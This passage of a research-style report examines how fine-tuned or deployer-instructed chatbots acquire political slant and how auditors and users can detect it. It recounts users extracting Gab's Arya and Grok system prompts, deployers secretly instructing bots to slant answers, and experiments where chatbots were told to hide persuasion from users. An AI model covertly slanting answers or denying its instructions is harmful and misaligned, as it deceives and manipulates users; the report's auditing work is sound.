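Kamińska and Klynina call the result a "Fine-Tuning Paradox", in which the Ukrainian-oriented model is the weakest against Russian disinformation and the Russian-oriented one, Saiga, is the strongest. But MamayLM, which was also made for Ukrainian users and was meant to protect Ukraine's information space, scored within half a point of Saiga. The two Ukrainian-oriented models were at opposite ends of the table, so a model's national orientation did not predict whether it would score well or badly.

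#### The effect of language and format

The gap between Lapa and Saiga on the structured prompts grew from 15 points in English to 19 in Ukrainian and 27.5 in Russian. Kamińska and Klynina conclude that Russian pushed Lapa away from the facts and Saiga towards them. Their measure supports only part of this. For each question, they calculated how far a model's score lay from the average of all four:

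$$d_m = p_m - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k$$

Here $p_m$ is the share that model $m$ gave to the factual position. The four values of $d$ add up to zero, so when Lapa's value falls, the other three rise by the same total even if those models' answers haven't changed. Saiga averaged 5.5 points above the four-model average in English and 9 above it in Russian. Lapa went from 9.5 points below the average in English to 18.5 below in Russian, which could account for nearly all of Saiga's increase.

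Comparing two models avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on the prompt format. In Russian, MamayLM scored 7.5 points higher than Gemma on the structured prompts and 6.5 points lower on the conversational ones. An auditor who used only one format would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about whether adaptation had made the model more or less resistant to the Russian narratives.

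Gemma gave the strangest answer. Under the structured prompt in Russian, it listed seven arguments that Ukrainians are a distinct nation and six that they are one people with Russians. It wrote that the evidence for the first position was significantly stronger, but gave that position 35%, compared with 75% under the conversational prompt. The percentage can therefore contradict the text it is supposed to summarise, which is a problem for a study that relies on percentages.

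Results on some subjects barely changed. In Russian, using the structured format, all four models gave exactly 75% to the factual position on Crimea, and two of them produced identical texts. On Bucha and Mariupol, Lapa never fell below 60% in any language or format. Kamińska and Klynina attribute this stability to the amount of legal and forensic documentation in the training data. The identical texts may have a simpler explanation, since models that descend from the same weights and always choose the most likely token will produce the same text wherever fine-tuning changed little.

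#### Why the label did not predict the politics

Kamińska and Klynina think the training text explains Lapa's scores better than a tendency toward moderate numbers, which they rejected because scores of 30% and 40% are well past the midpoint. Lapa was presumably trained mostly on literary, cultural and everyday Ukrainian, with little political argument. Saiga's training text more likely included journalism and scholarship that rebut the Kremlin's claims, since Russian speakers have argued over those claims in public for decades. This explanation is plausible but remains a conjecture, because they did not examine either model's training text.

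They also suggest that Lapa had seen little Russian during fine-tuning and so fell back on what Gemma had learned. This cannot fully explain Lapa's score, because Gemma scored 70% on the same prompts and a model that reverted to it should have scored about the same. Lapa was also 12 points below the four-model average in Ukrainian, the language it was made for.

Adapting a model to a language does not make it defend the country where people speak that language. A ministry in Kyiv that chose Lapa because of its name would have got the weakest of the four models against these narratives. The study documents a change in political defaults but found no sign that anyone intended it.

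The evidence has other limits. All four models share one base, and all ten narratives concern one war. Users seldom ask for percentages. Each question was run five times with the randomness switched off, so the repeats were bound to agree and don't show how the scores would vary with slightly different wording. The "factual" side is also clearer for some questions than for others. Kamińska and Klynina contrast the legal record on Crimea with continuing historical disputes like those over NATO's expansion.

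### Platforms and their owners

The instructions given to chatbots run by social networks have sometimes become public, and they are better evidence of intent than any pattern in the answers. The best-known case is Grok, which xAI offers on the social network X. In February 2025, users who asked Grok for its instructions found that it had been told to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had added it without approval.

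In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. On 15 May, xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company then began to publish Grok's prompts. When the bot praised Hitler in July, outsiders could therefore see that xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

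xAI's apology on 12 July 2025 blamed an update to the code around the bot, and said that the underlying model was not at fault. Another episode the same month involved no explicit political instruction. Asked for its opinion on contested subjects, the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk had said about them. xAI explained that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and looked for the company's or Musk's in order to align itself with them.

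Arya is the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the American far right. In April 2024, users got Arya to print its system prompt. The prompt instructed it to be unbiased and impartial, but also to believe that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 American election was rigged. An extracted prompt is weaker evidence than a published one because a model can invent text, but this one was specific and matched the positions Arya took.

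Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, opened an AI search tool in August 2025, built on Perplexity's technology. Axios compared the tool with Perplexity's public site and found that Truth Social's version relied heavily on conservative outlets such as Fox News. Perplexity said that its business customers can restrict which sources the software uses, and that Truth Social chose the sources for its tool. The tool still sometimes contradicted Trump, for example on whether the 2020 election was stolen, so choosing the sources did not give Truth Social full control over the answers.

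### The cases compared

The table separates evidence of what a deployer wanted from evidence of how its model behaves. "Closed" refers to the service people use, even if the company has published the weights of a related or older model.

| Case | Access | Evidence of a political aim | Evidence of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE version of ChatGPT | Closed | One unnamed person; OpenAI confirmed only the government use | None public |
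| Humain Chat | Closed | Chief executive's general statement about values | Press speculation about censorship |
| Jais 2 | Open-weight | Developers state an aim of even treatment | Developers' own check |
| GigaChat | Open-weight, and a hosted service | Named executive offers to adapt it to a country's wishes | Outside tests of older versions, one of them informal |
| Lapa, MamayLM and Saiga | Open-weight | None of a slant towards Russian narratives | Outside audit of ten narratives |
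| Grok on X | Closed | Instructions that xAI published or confirmed | Public posts |
| Gab's Arya | Closed | Instructions that users extracted | Answers that matched them |
| Truth Social's search | Closed | Perplexity's account of how customers select sources | Journalists' comparison with the public version |

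## What users notice in conversation

Gab's users found Arya's political instructions by getting the chatbot to print them, but most people never try this. A user who only reads the answers may notice a slant, work out that it is deliberate, or keep it from changing their opinion, and someone who can do one of these may fail at the others. In experiments, about half of people recognise a strong political slant when a researcher asks about it, but noticing it seems to do little to keep it from changing their opinions. A single conversation gives users almost no basis for deciding whether the slant is deliberate.

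### Noticing a slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They added a hidden instruction to each message to make the chatbot answer as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen. The partisan instructions also included a direction to avoid words such as "liberal" and "Republican" that would reveal the chatbot's slant. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbot might be biased. After two tasks, they asked participants in a survey whether the AI models had seemed "biased in any way".

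Of the 188 people who had used a partisan version, 101 (54%) answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes" when asked whether it was biased, and the rate was the same in both parties. The study's tables imply that 17 of the 111 people with the neutral version (15%) also called it biased. If retuned chatbots are uncommon, these false alarms can outnumber the correct suspicions. Suppose one chatbot in ten had a partisan instruction like these. Among 1,000 users, about 54 of the 100 with a partisan chatbot and 138 of the 900 with a neutral one would suspect bias, so only 28% of the suspicions would be correct.

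The 54% may also be higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the survey question itself made people suspicious. Participants didn't have to say which way the chatbot leaned, so some may have said yes for the wrong reason.

People seem to find slant easier to judge when they can compare answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to compare unlabelled answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. They collected 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2025).

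In one example, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. Readers rated the answer as left-leaning, but they may have been responding to its open stance rather than noticing the omissions.

A perceived slant is different from an actual one. Hall told Harrison that a correct answer may not seem neutral and that an answer people find neutral may be wrong. When instructed to be neutral, the models gave answers that seemed less biased and used more words such as "balance" and "complex". A deployer could presumably use the same words to hide a slant.

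The best recent measurement of concealed influence comes from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Search users picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of its users picked one and only 22.3% reported any bias.

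In another group, the chatbot was also instructed to hide what it was doing. Its users chose a sponsored book 40.7% of the time, and 14.6% reported bias. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence somewhat, but its users still chose sponsored books nearly twice as often as people using search. Those who noticed the bias usually identified the sponsored books correctly, so the main difficulty was noticing it at all. People may be more alert to bias in politics than in book recommendations, so the figures may not carry over directly.

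### Resisting a slant

In one of Fisher and colleagues' tasks, participants gave their opinions on two obscure political topics before and after asking the chatbot about them. One topic was a conservative cause, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder, and the other was a liberal one, such as keeping a 1900 law against wildlife trafficking. Each participant had to send at least three messages, and they sent five on average.

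Democrats who used the conservative chatbot moved further towards supporting the conservative causes than Democrats who used the neutral one. Their odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high (regression coefficient 0.98; $e^{0.98} \approx 2.7$). On the liberal causes, the conservative chatbot multiplied the odds of a larger conservative shift by about four in both parties. The liberal chatbot reduced support for conservative causes in both parties but did not increase support for liberal ones, possibly because the neutral chatbot had already moved people in that direction.

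In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among four services and could revise their budget after talking to the chatbot. The table gives the average percentage-point change in each service's share when the chatbot leaned against the participant's party.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
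| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All the changes were in the direction of the chatbot's politics, although the last one is small enough to be due to chance. The partisan and neutral versions used much the same persuasive techniques in this task, but the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness.

People who recognised the bias shifted about as much as those who didn't, but the study may have missed a difference. The survey asked about bias only at the end, after the conversation had affected people's opinions and their view of the chatbot, and with 188 people a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The paper also describes recognition as a control variable in the main analysis. If recognition was used only that way, the regression would show whether people who noticed the bias moved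 further left or right overall, but could miss that they moved less in both directions.

The same caution applies to the finding about knowledge of AI. About a third of the Democrats and just under half of the Republicans said they knew more about AI than most people. Fisher and colleagues report that the bias had less effect on the Democrats who said this when the topic was a conservative cause, with weaker hints of the same pattern in two of the budget results. They call the evidence "hypothesis-generating" because people rated their own knowledge and may have differed in other ways. It is weak support for their suggestion that AI education could be a more robust remedy than changing the models alone.

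A larger study also found that people can notice a slant and still follow the answer. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans checked headlines with a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot. The chatbots could search only news outlets on their own side and fact-checking sites, and coloured badges showed each source's leaning.

Most participants judged the chatbot's politics correctly, but its verdicts still changed how much they trusted headlines. When it wrongly called a true headline false, their trust in the headline fell by about one point on a five-point scale, as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called such a headline true. Political distance from the chatbot made a small difference in one of the two experiments, for true headlines that favoured the other side. Both chatbots gave the correct verdict at least 80% of the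 time, so participants had reason to trust them, but they were poor at spotting the wrong verdicts.

### When a warning helps

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested what happens when people hear about a bias before the conversation starts. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each then had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

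Beforehand, a quarter of participants saw no message. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased and are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". The remaining half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, which might bias its answers against their own side. Half of this group saw a stronger version, which added true facts about the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of him beside a politician from the opposing party.

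Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the lighter partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. The general warning made almost no difference. In the transcripts, people who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply dismissing the chatbot.

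This result is compatible with the finding that recognising bias didn't help. People who are warned in advance can doubt each argument as it arrives, but many participants in the earlier study may have become suspicious only near the end, or when they were surveyed about bias. The partisan warning also named an opponent, whereas a vague sense that a chatbot is "biased in any way" is closer to the general warning, which also failed.

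The tasks also differed, since people who already believed that tax cuts pay for themselves had a position to defend, while few people have firm views on covenant marriage. DiGiuseppe and Robison also randomly assigned the warnings to groups of more than 500, so they could detect an effect that the smaller study would probably have missed. Even with the stronger warning, nearly three quarters of the persuasive effect remained.

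Timing can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (March 2026), 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences, and their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Most were unaware of the bias, and warning them before or after they wrote did not reduce its influence. Perhaps people accepting suggested phrases have less chance to argue back than people in a debate. In the shopping experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered the rate at which people chose promoted books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

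More specific notices worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* by Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026). In the study, 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For some participants, the interface labelled manipulative replies during the conversation, highlighted the wording and explained the aim it might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim. In an earlier round of interviews, one user said the labels clarified a "feeling that it was trying to push me". But the researchers had built the chatbot and chosen its aim. Users of a city council's application would get no such notices unless someone had already discovered the slant and built a way to flag it.

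Warnings can also make people less likely to give up mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the view most economists hold, and the stronger warning reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their mistaken belief from 34.4% to 22.1%. A campaign that calls a chatbot partisan could therefore make people less receptive to it even when it is accurate, although it could also protect them if the model is slanted.

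### Slant that is hard to see in one answer

An answer can shift opinion without containing a false statement. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read short accounts of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. The accounts came from Wikipedia or from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote ordinary, liberal and conservative versions, all factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

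The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia, 3.57 after the ordinary AI version, 3.67 after the liberal one and 3.36 after the conservative one. The liberal version influenced readers of every political persuasion, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives. These shifts are small, but Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that they might accumulate over many uses, which nobody has yet tested. He also said that famous events would probably have produced no effect. The ordinary version matters most for judging a retuned model because it shows that a model can shift opinion without being asked to take a side.

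Real conversations contain similarly subtle slants. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users who put identical questions to their own accounts in the last days before the American midterm elections of November 2026, twice with memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. AI judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since their sources and tone barely differed. A user is unlikely to notice such a small shift in a single answer, especially when it favours their own side.

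Omission is even harder to spot, because reading an answer carefully is not enough to find what it leaves out, such as the court ruling in the Orlen example. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) distinguishes several forms of omission, including citing only the facts that support one side, leaving out the background needed to understand an event, and covering a policy's costs but not its benefits.

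None of these experiments tested whether people notice when a chatbot only leaves information out of a political conversation. The shopping study comes closest, because its chatbot also influenced people through what it highlighted. About 15% of users noticed this influence when the chatbot tried to hide it.

### Checks one user can make

A user who correctly notices a slant can't tell from the answer whether it is a default of the base model, a side effect of fine-tuning or the result of a deliberate instruction. To learn more, the user has to compare answers. The slant people perceive is also a poor guide to what the developer intended. In the Stanford study, people rated models from Elon Musk's company xAI, which promotes its output as unbiased, as the second most left-leaning.

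Users comparing answers should start in a new conversation with memory switched off, so that earlier questions don't affect the answers. They should also ask the same question several times to see how much the answers usually vary. A difference between the answers to two versions of a question means little unless it is larger than that variation.

Users can check for unequal treatment by swapping the sides in a request. A resident using Ask the City could ask for the best arguments for closing the port of Orlen, then for the best arguments against. The resident could also describe the same scandal twice, naming a government minister the first time and an opposition leader the second. A refusal or a string of caveats on only one side is a sign of unequal treatment. Swapping sides can also reveal an omission. If the court ruling appears only when the resident asks for arguments against the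 plan, the application had the information but left it out of its neutral answer.

When a user asks a model to argue each side of a political issue, unequal answers may be justified, since the evidence for the two sides is often unequal. Similar answers are only weak evidence that the model's defaults are balanced, because models usually argue whichever side a user requests, whatever their defaults. Comparing the answers also can't identify who caused a difference.

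**Users can ask the same question in another language.** If a model refuses in one language and answers fully in another, the topic is not off limits in every language. GLM-Z1, for example, answered questions about Tiananmen in English and refused them in Chinese. But models that nobody has retuned also vary by language, because their training texts differ. The scores of the four related models tested on Russian war narratives also changed with the language of the question. Matching answers don't rule out a deliberate change, since a system prompt or a steering direction can affect every language. The user also needs to read both languages well enough to tell a political difference from a clumsy translation.

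**Comparing hosts.** Users of an open-weight model can put the same question to a copy run by another company or on their own computer. Of the three checks, this is the most informative about changes made outside the weights. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions on its developer's service and answered all of them elsewhere. A consistent difference suggests that at least one host has added an instruction or filter, compressed the model, or served a different version, but it doesn't show which.

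If both copies give the same slanted answer, the slant may be in the weights they share. The user would then need to compare the model with its base model (Heron-Civic with Heron in the earlier example) to see whether the modifier introduced the slant. These comparisons are reliable only if the hosts name their models truthfully. A closed model may have no independent copy to test.

**A chatbot's denial that it has political instructions is weak evidence.** The deployer can instruct it to deny them or to keep them confidential. Fine-tuning and steering leave no instructions in the conversation for it to repeat, and a model cannot read its own weights to find out how someone changed them, so its answer can be plausible but wrong.

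An admission is somewhat better evidence, but a model can invent a system prompt, especially if the user's question suggests what it should contain. A user who gets an admission should ask again in several new conversations, without quoting any of the text, and check whether the model gives the same wording. The reported prompt is more credible if it is specific and predicts answers the user hasn't yet seen. The user should still save the full exchange with the date, the exact question and the name of the service, because the deployer can change the instructions at any time.

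## Measuring a political shift with questions

An auditor tests for a political shift more systematically than a suspicious user does by hand. The auditor chooses two or more models, writes many questions in pairs, varies their wording and language, and fixes the settings and scoring rules in advance. The auditor then scores the answers, checks the scores against human readers' judgments and compares the results. A mistake at any of these steps can hide a real shift or make one appear where there is none.

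### The models to compare

The first comparison for a retuned model is with its base model. In the running example, the auditor runs Heron and Heron-Civic on the same machine, at the same numerical precision and without a system prompt, and asks both models and Ask the City the same questions. Any difference between Heron and Heron-Civic comes from the weights. If Ask the City really uses Heron-Civic, which needs a separate test, then any difference between those two comes from something the host or the council added.

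If someone else has adapted Heron to the same language, the auditor should include that version too, to measure how far ordinary adaptation moves the answers.

The auditor should also write down which results would count as a shift before testing the models. Two models will differ on some of several hundred questions by chance, so anyone who sets the criteria after seeing the answers can find a few differences that seem to show a shift. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) publicly registered the systems, topics, scripts and main comparisons before collecting data.

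### Questions with the sides exchanged

A model's criticism of a government may be fair. To distinguish bias from fair judgement, the auditor swaps the parties in a question but keeps the facts the same. Anthropic tests its Claude models with "paired prompts", which make the same request from opposing political viewpoints. Anthropic's score also reflects how well the model engages with opposing perspectives, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), and the company concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

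*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models answer differently when two countries swap roles. It used 61 scenarios of possible crimes under international law, with blanks for the aggressor and the target, and filled the blanks with 32 pairs of countries in both orders. Half of the country pairs were in conflict or political tension, such as Russia and Ukraine. The other half were controls, either real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, or invented ones. Seven open-weight models classified each act, rated its severity, defended the aggressor and defended the target, which gave 5,600 pairs of answers. An AI judge scored how much the two answers in each pair differed, from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, for a maximum of 15.

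All seven models treated rivals less evenly than the control countries, by between 0.50 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 2.11 points (Qwen3.5-122B). The controls are essential because two long answers always differ somewhat. When Abboud and colleagues reworded only a prompt's opening sentence and kept the countries the same, the answers still differed considerably. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points to that baseline for rivals and 0.57 for controls. Depth of argument had the highest raw score of the five dimensions, 1.18 out of 3, but rewording alone produced 0.94, so an auditor without a baseline would have mistaken most of that score for bias.

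Part of the unevenness came from models that analysed a scenario for one country but dismissed it as factually wrong for the other. Qwen3.5-122B did this in 22.3% of the pairs involving rivals. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest unevenness score, partly because it often refused both versions, so an even-handed model can still be of little use to someone who wants an answer.

Real names also carry real histories. A scenario in which Taiwan attacks China is less plausible than the reverse, and a model may respond to that rather than favour a side. This matters less for detecting retuning, because the base model learned the same history. The auditor can measure the gap between the two versions of a question in each model, then subtract one gap from the other:

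$$S = (F_{\text{gov}} - F_{\text{opp}})_{\text{derivative}} - (F_{\text{gov}} - F_{\text{opp}})_{\text{base}}$$

Here $F_{\text{gov}}$ is the percentage of answers that excuse some conduct by a government minister, and $F_{\text{opp}}$ is the percentage that excuse the same conduct by an opposition leader. Suppose 30% of Heron's answers excuse the minister and 25% excuse the opposition leader, while the figures for Heron-Civic are 55% and 30%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 25, so $S$ is 20. If Heron-Civic's figures were instead 55% and 50%, $S$ would be zero, because its answers would have become more lenient towards both sides by the same amount.

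### Why forced-choice tests mislead

Many published measurements come from questionnaires on which the model must agree or disagree with statements. These are quick to score, but the scores reflect the model's answering habits as well as its political positions. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, classified 36 of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test as right-leaning and 20 as left-leaning. By their estimate, a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would score about 0.26 points to the right on a normalised scale. Fine-tuning that only made a model more likely to agree could therefore look like a shift to the right.

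Some models do the opposite and reject most proposals, whatever their political direction. In Barmettler's referendum test, Grok 4.20 voted No on 45 of 48 Swiss proposals. It rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, so it would have looked conservative on a test made up mainly of progressive proposals. Across the eight models compared, a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether its votes leaned left or right, although eight is a small sample.

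An average score can also hide large differences between topics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some topics cancelled out strongly conservative ones on others. Someone who changed a model's answers only on policing might barely affect its average score.

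Forced choices can still reveal a shift that barely shows in ordinary prose, as they did for the fine-tuned Gemma. An auditor who uses them should include equal numbers of statements leaning each way and report the results by topic. But the main evidence should come from the kinds of requests users make, such as "What should I know about the plan to close the port of Orlen?"

### Wording and language

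If a model changes its answer when the auditor rephrases a question, the first answer is weak evidence of its political defaults. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, most of them international disputes. They asked each question directly, with an argument for the other side, with arguments for both sides, in a reversed form and, where relevant, in the languages of the countries involved. Each version had three paraphrases.

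Models kept the same stance throughout in 118 of 216 cases (55%). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on only five issues, and Mistral 7B on 19. The language of the question had the strongest effect, and models tended to support the side whose language was used.

Some of the reversed questions were not true opposites. "Are the Palestinians entitled to their land?" became "Are the Israelis entitled to their land?", and a model can answer yes to both without contradicting itself. Many other questions offered a choice of only two countries, which helps explain why the models nearly always took a side. Auditors who reverse questions should check that agreeing with both versions would be inconsistent.

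The language of a test can change which of two models appears further to the left. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass Test in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis. Some of those pairs had scored close together in English.

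When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official translations with independent ones, the broad pattern survived, but the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the test. They also discuss a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting guides and found almost no differences between five Western European languages. Auditors therefore have to measure the effect of language in each audit.

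The safest comparison is between Heron and Heron-Civic within each language, using the same translation for both. Repeating it with a second, independent translation shows whether the result depends on one translator's wording.

### The politics of the person asking

Models also adapt their answers to cues about the user, including when the user is an auditor. In April 2026 Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. They kept the questions the same and changed only the sentence before them, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

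On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time when the asker gave no identity. When the asker was a conservative Republican, the range fell to 14% to 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. It rose to 85% to 93% when the asker was a progressive Democrat.

The asymmetry may arise because the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time when no identity was given and 87% of the time when the asker identified as progressive. When asked to describe the asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies. But a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, and Törnberg and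 Schimmel accept that the sentence identifying the asker as a Republican probably works to some extent as an instruction to answer like one.

They also tried describing the user as a student, a retiree or an "ordinary American", without stating any politics. The answers changed far less than they did for the Republican. A test that gives the user no identity may therefore be a fair guide to what people see when they don't state their politics, but not to what a declared partisan sees.

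If Heron and Heron-Civic adapt their answers to the auditor equally, comparing their scores cancels out the effect. But fine-tuning can change how much a model adapts. Heron might give supporters and opponents of the port closure different answers, while Heron-Civic gives both the government's view. An auditor who never states an identity could miss this, so the auditor should ask each question three times: once with no identity, once as a supporter and once as an opponent.

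### Settings and dates

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At zero the choice isn't random, so repeating a question usually adds nothing. At higher temperatures, repeating it shows how much the answers vary. The auditor should use the same temperature for every model, and should use the deployer's setting if it is known. Each question should start a new conversation.

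Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, measured how much chatbots' scores vary between runs when the auditor does not control the service. Five chatbot configurations scored 40 actions by American presidents on a scale from −5 to +5, twice a day for 30 days. Two runs on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points, most likely because the order of the actions in the prompt changed each day.

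Three of the services also changed during the month with little or no sign in the interface. When Mistral moved users to a new version of its product, the average size of its scores fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral scores on five days in the week before its successor came out, then returned to normal, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

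An auditor who tested one service in the first week and another in the second could mistake such a change for retuning. Alternating between the models on the same days prevents this, and repeating part of the test on a later date shows whether the result lasts. The problem affects the comparison with Ask the City but not the one between Heron and Heron-Civic, because downloaded weights don't change by themselves.

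### Scoring the four parts

A single bias score can hide the change the auditor is looking for, so each answer needs a separate score for each part of a political default. The table uses the invented plan to close the port of Orlen as its example.

| Part | What the scorer records | Sign of a shift towards the government |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | Whether the answer takes a side, and which | More answers recommend that parliament pass the plan |
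| Refusal | Whether the model declines all or part of the request | It declines to give the case against the plan but gives the case for it |
| Omission | Which facts are missing from a list written beforehand | The court ruling and the food price forecast disappear |
| Framing | Loaded wording where the facts are the same | Critics "grumble" while ministers "explain" |

The list of facts has to be final before anyone reads the answers. Otherwise the scorer may add a fact because one model happened to leave it out.

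Refusals are the hardest responses to average. Many audits either discard them or give them the middle score, as if the model had expressed a moderate view. Timoneda counted refusal as a separate outcome in 7,500 conversations with six systems. In most of the conversations, a scripted user revealed a political identity over several messages, asked a direct question and then pressed twice for an answer. Two AI judges scored positions on abortion from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

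| System | Answers that took no position on abortion | Average position when it took one, from the lowest-scoring to the highest-scoring group of users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate, but only 65 answers |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

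Scoring refusals at 5 would make every system except GPT-5.5 look fairly centrist, even though Gemma never took a position and DeepSeek occasionally gave conservatives and liberals nearly opposite answers. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only 3% of its answers to everyone else. The averages for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok include only the minority of answers that took a position, so they are less certain than GPT-5.5's.

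Timoneda's definition of refusal includes answers that set out both sides of the abortion debate without endorsing either, which many people would call good answers. An audit for retuning should count these separately from answers that decline to discuss the subject, because only the second kind withholds information. If Heron explains a border dispute without taking sides and Heron-Civic changes the subject, both answers would count as refusals under this definition, and the audit would miss the difference between them.

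The same study shows how an average can hide a change between versions. With refusals scored at 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 on abortion and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. When Grok 3 took a position, its answers to strongly liberal users averaged 9.2. Grok 4.3 no longer shifted its answers towards liberal users' views, giving the same group averages between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still shifted them towards conservative users' views. Timoneda could make this comparison only because he had saved conversations with Grok 3, which is no longer available.

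### Checking the scores against human readers

Few auditors can read thousands of answers, so most have another language model score them. Its reliability depends on the task. In the study by Alali and colleagues, human checkers confirmed 58 of 60 labels for which side an answer took. Scoring how far an answer leans is harder. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared the average score of three AI judges with human ratings on a seven-point scale from left to right. The correlation was 0.626 on 100 answers drawn from the condition where the judges agreed least.

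In *Poli-Bias*, two human readers scored 50 pairs of answers without seeing the AI judge's scores. On the pairs chosen at random, agreement between the humans was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between the judge and the humans was 0.69. With the difficult pairs included, these fell to 0.75 and 0.50. A second AI judge gave scores 1.52 to 2.17 points higher than the first but ranked the models almost identically. An absolute score therefore means little unless the judge is named, but comparisons between models depend less on which judge is used.

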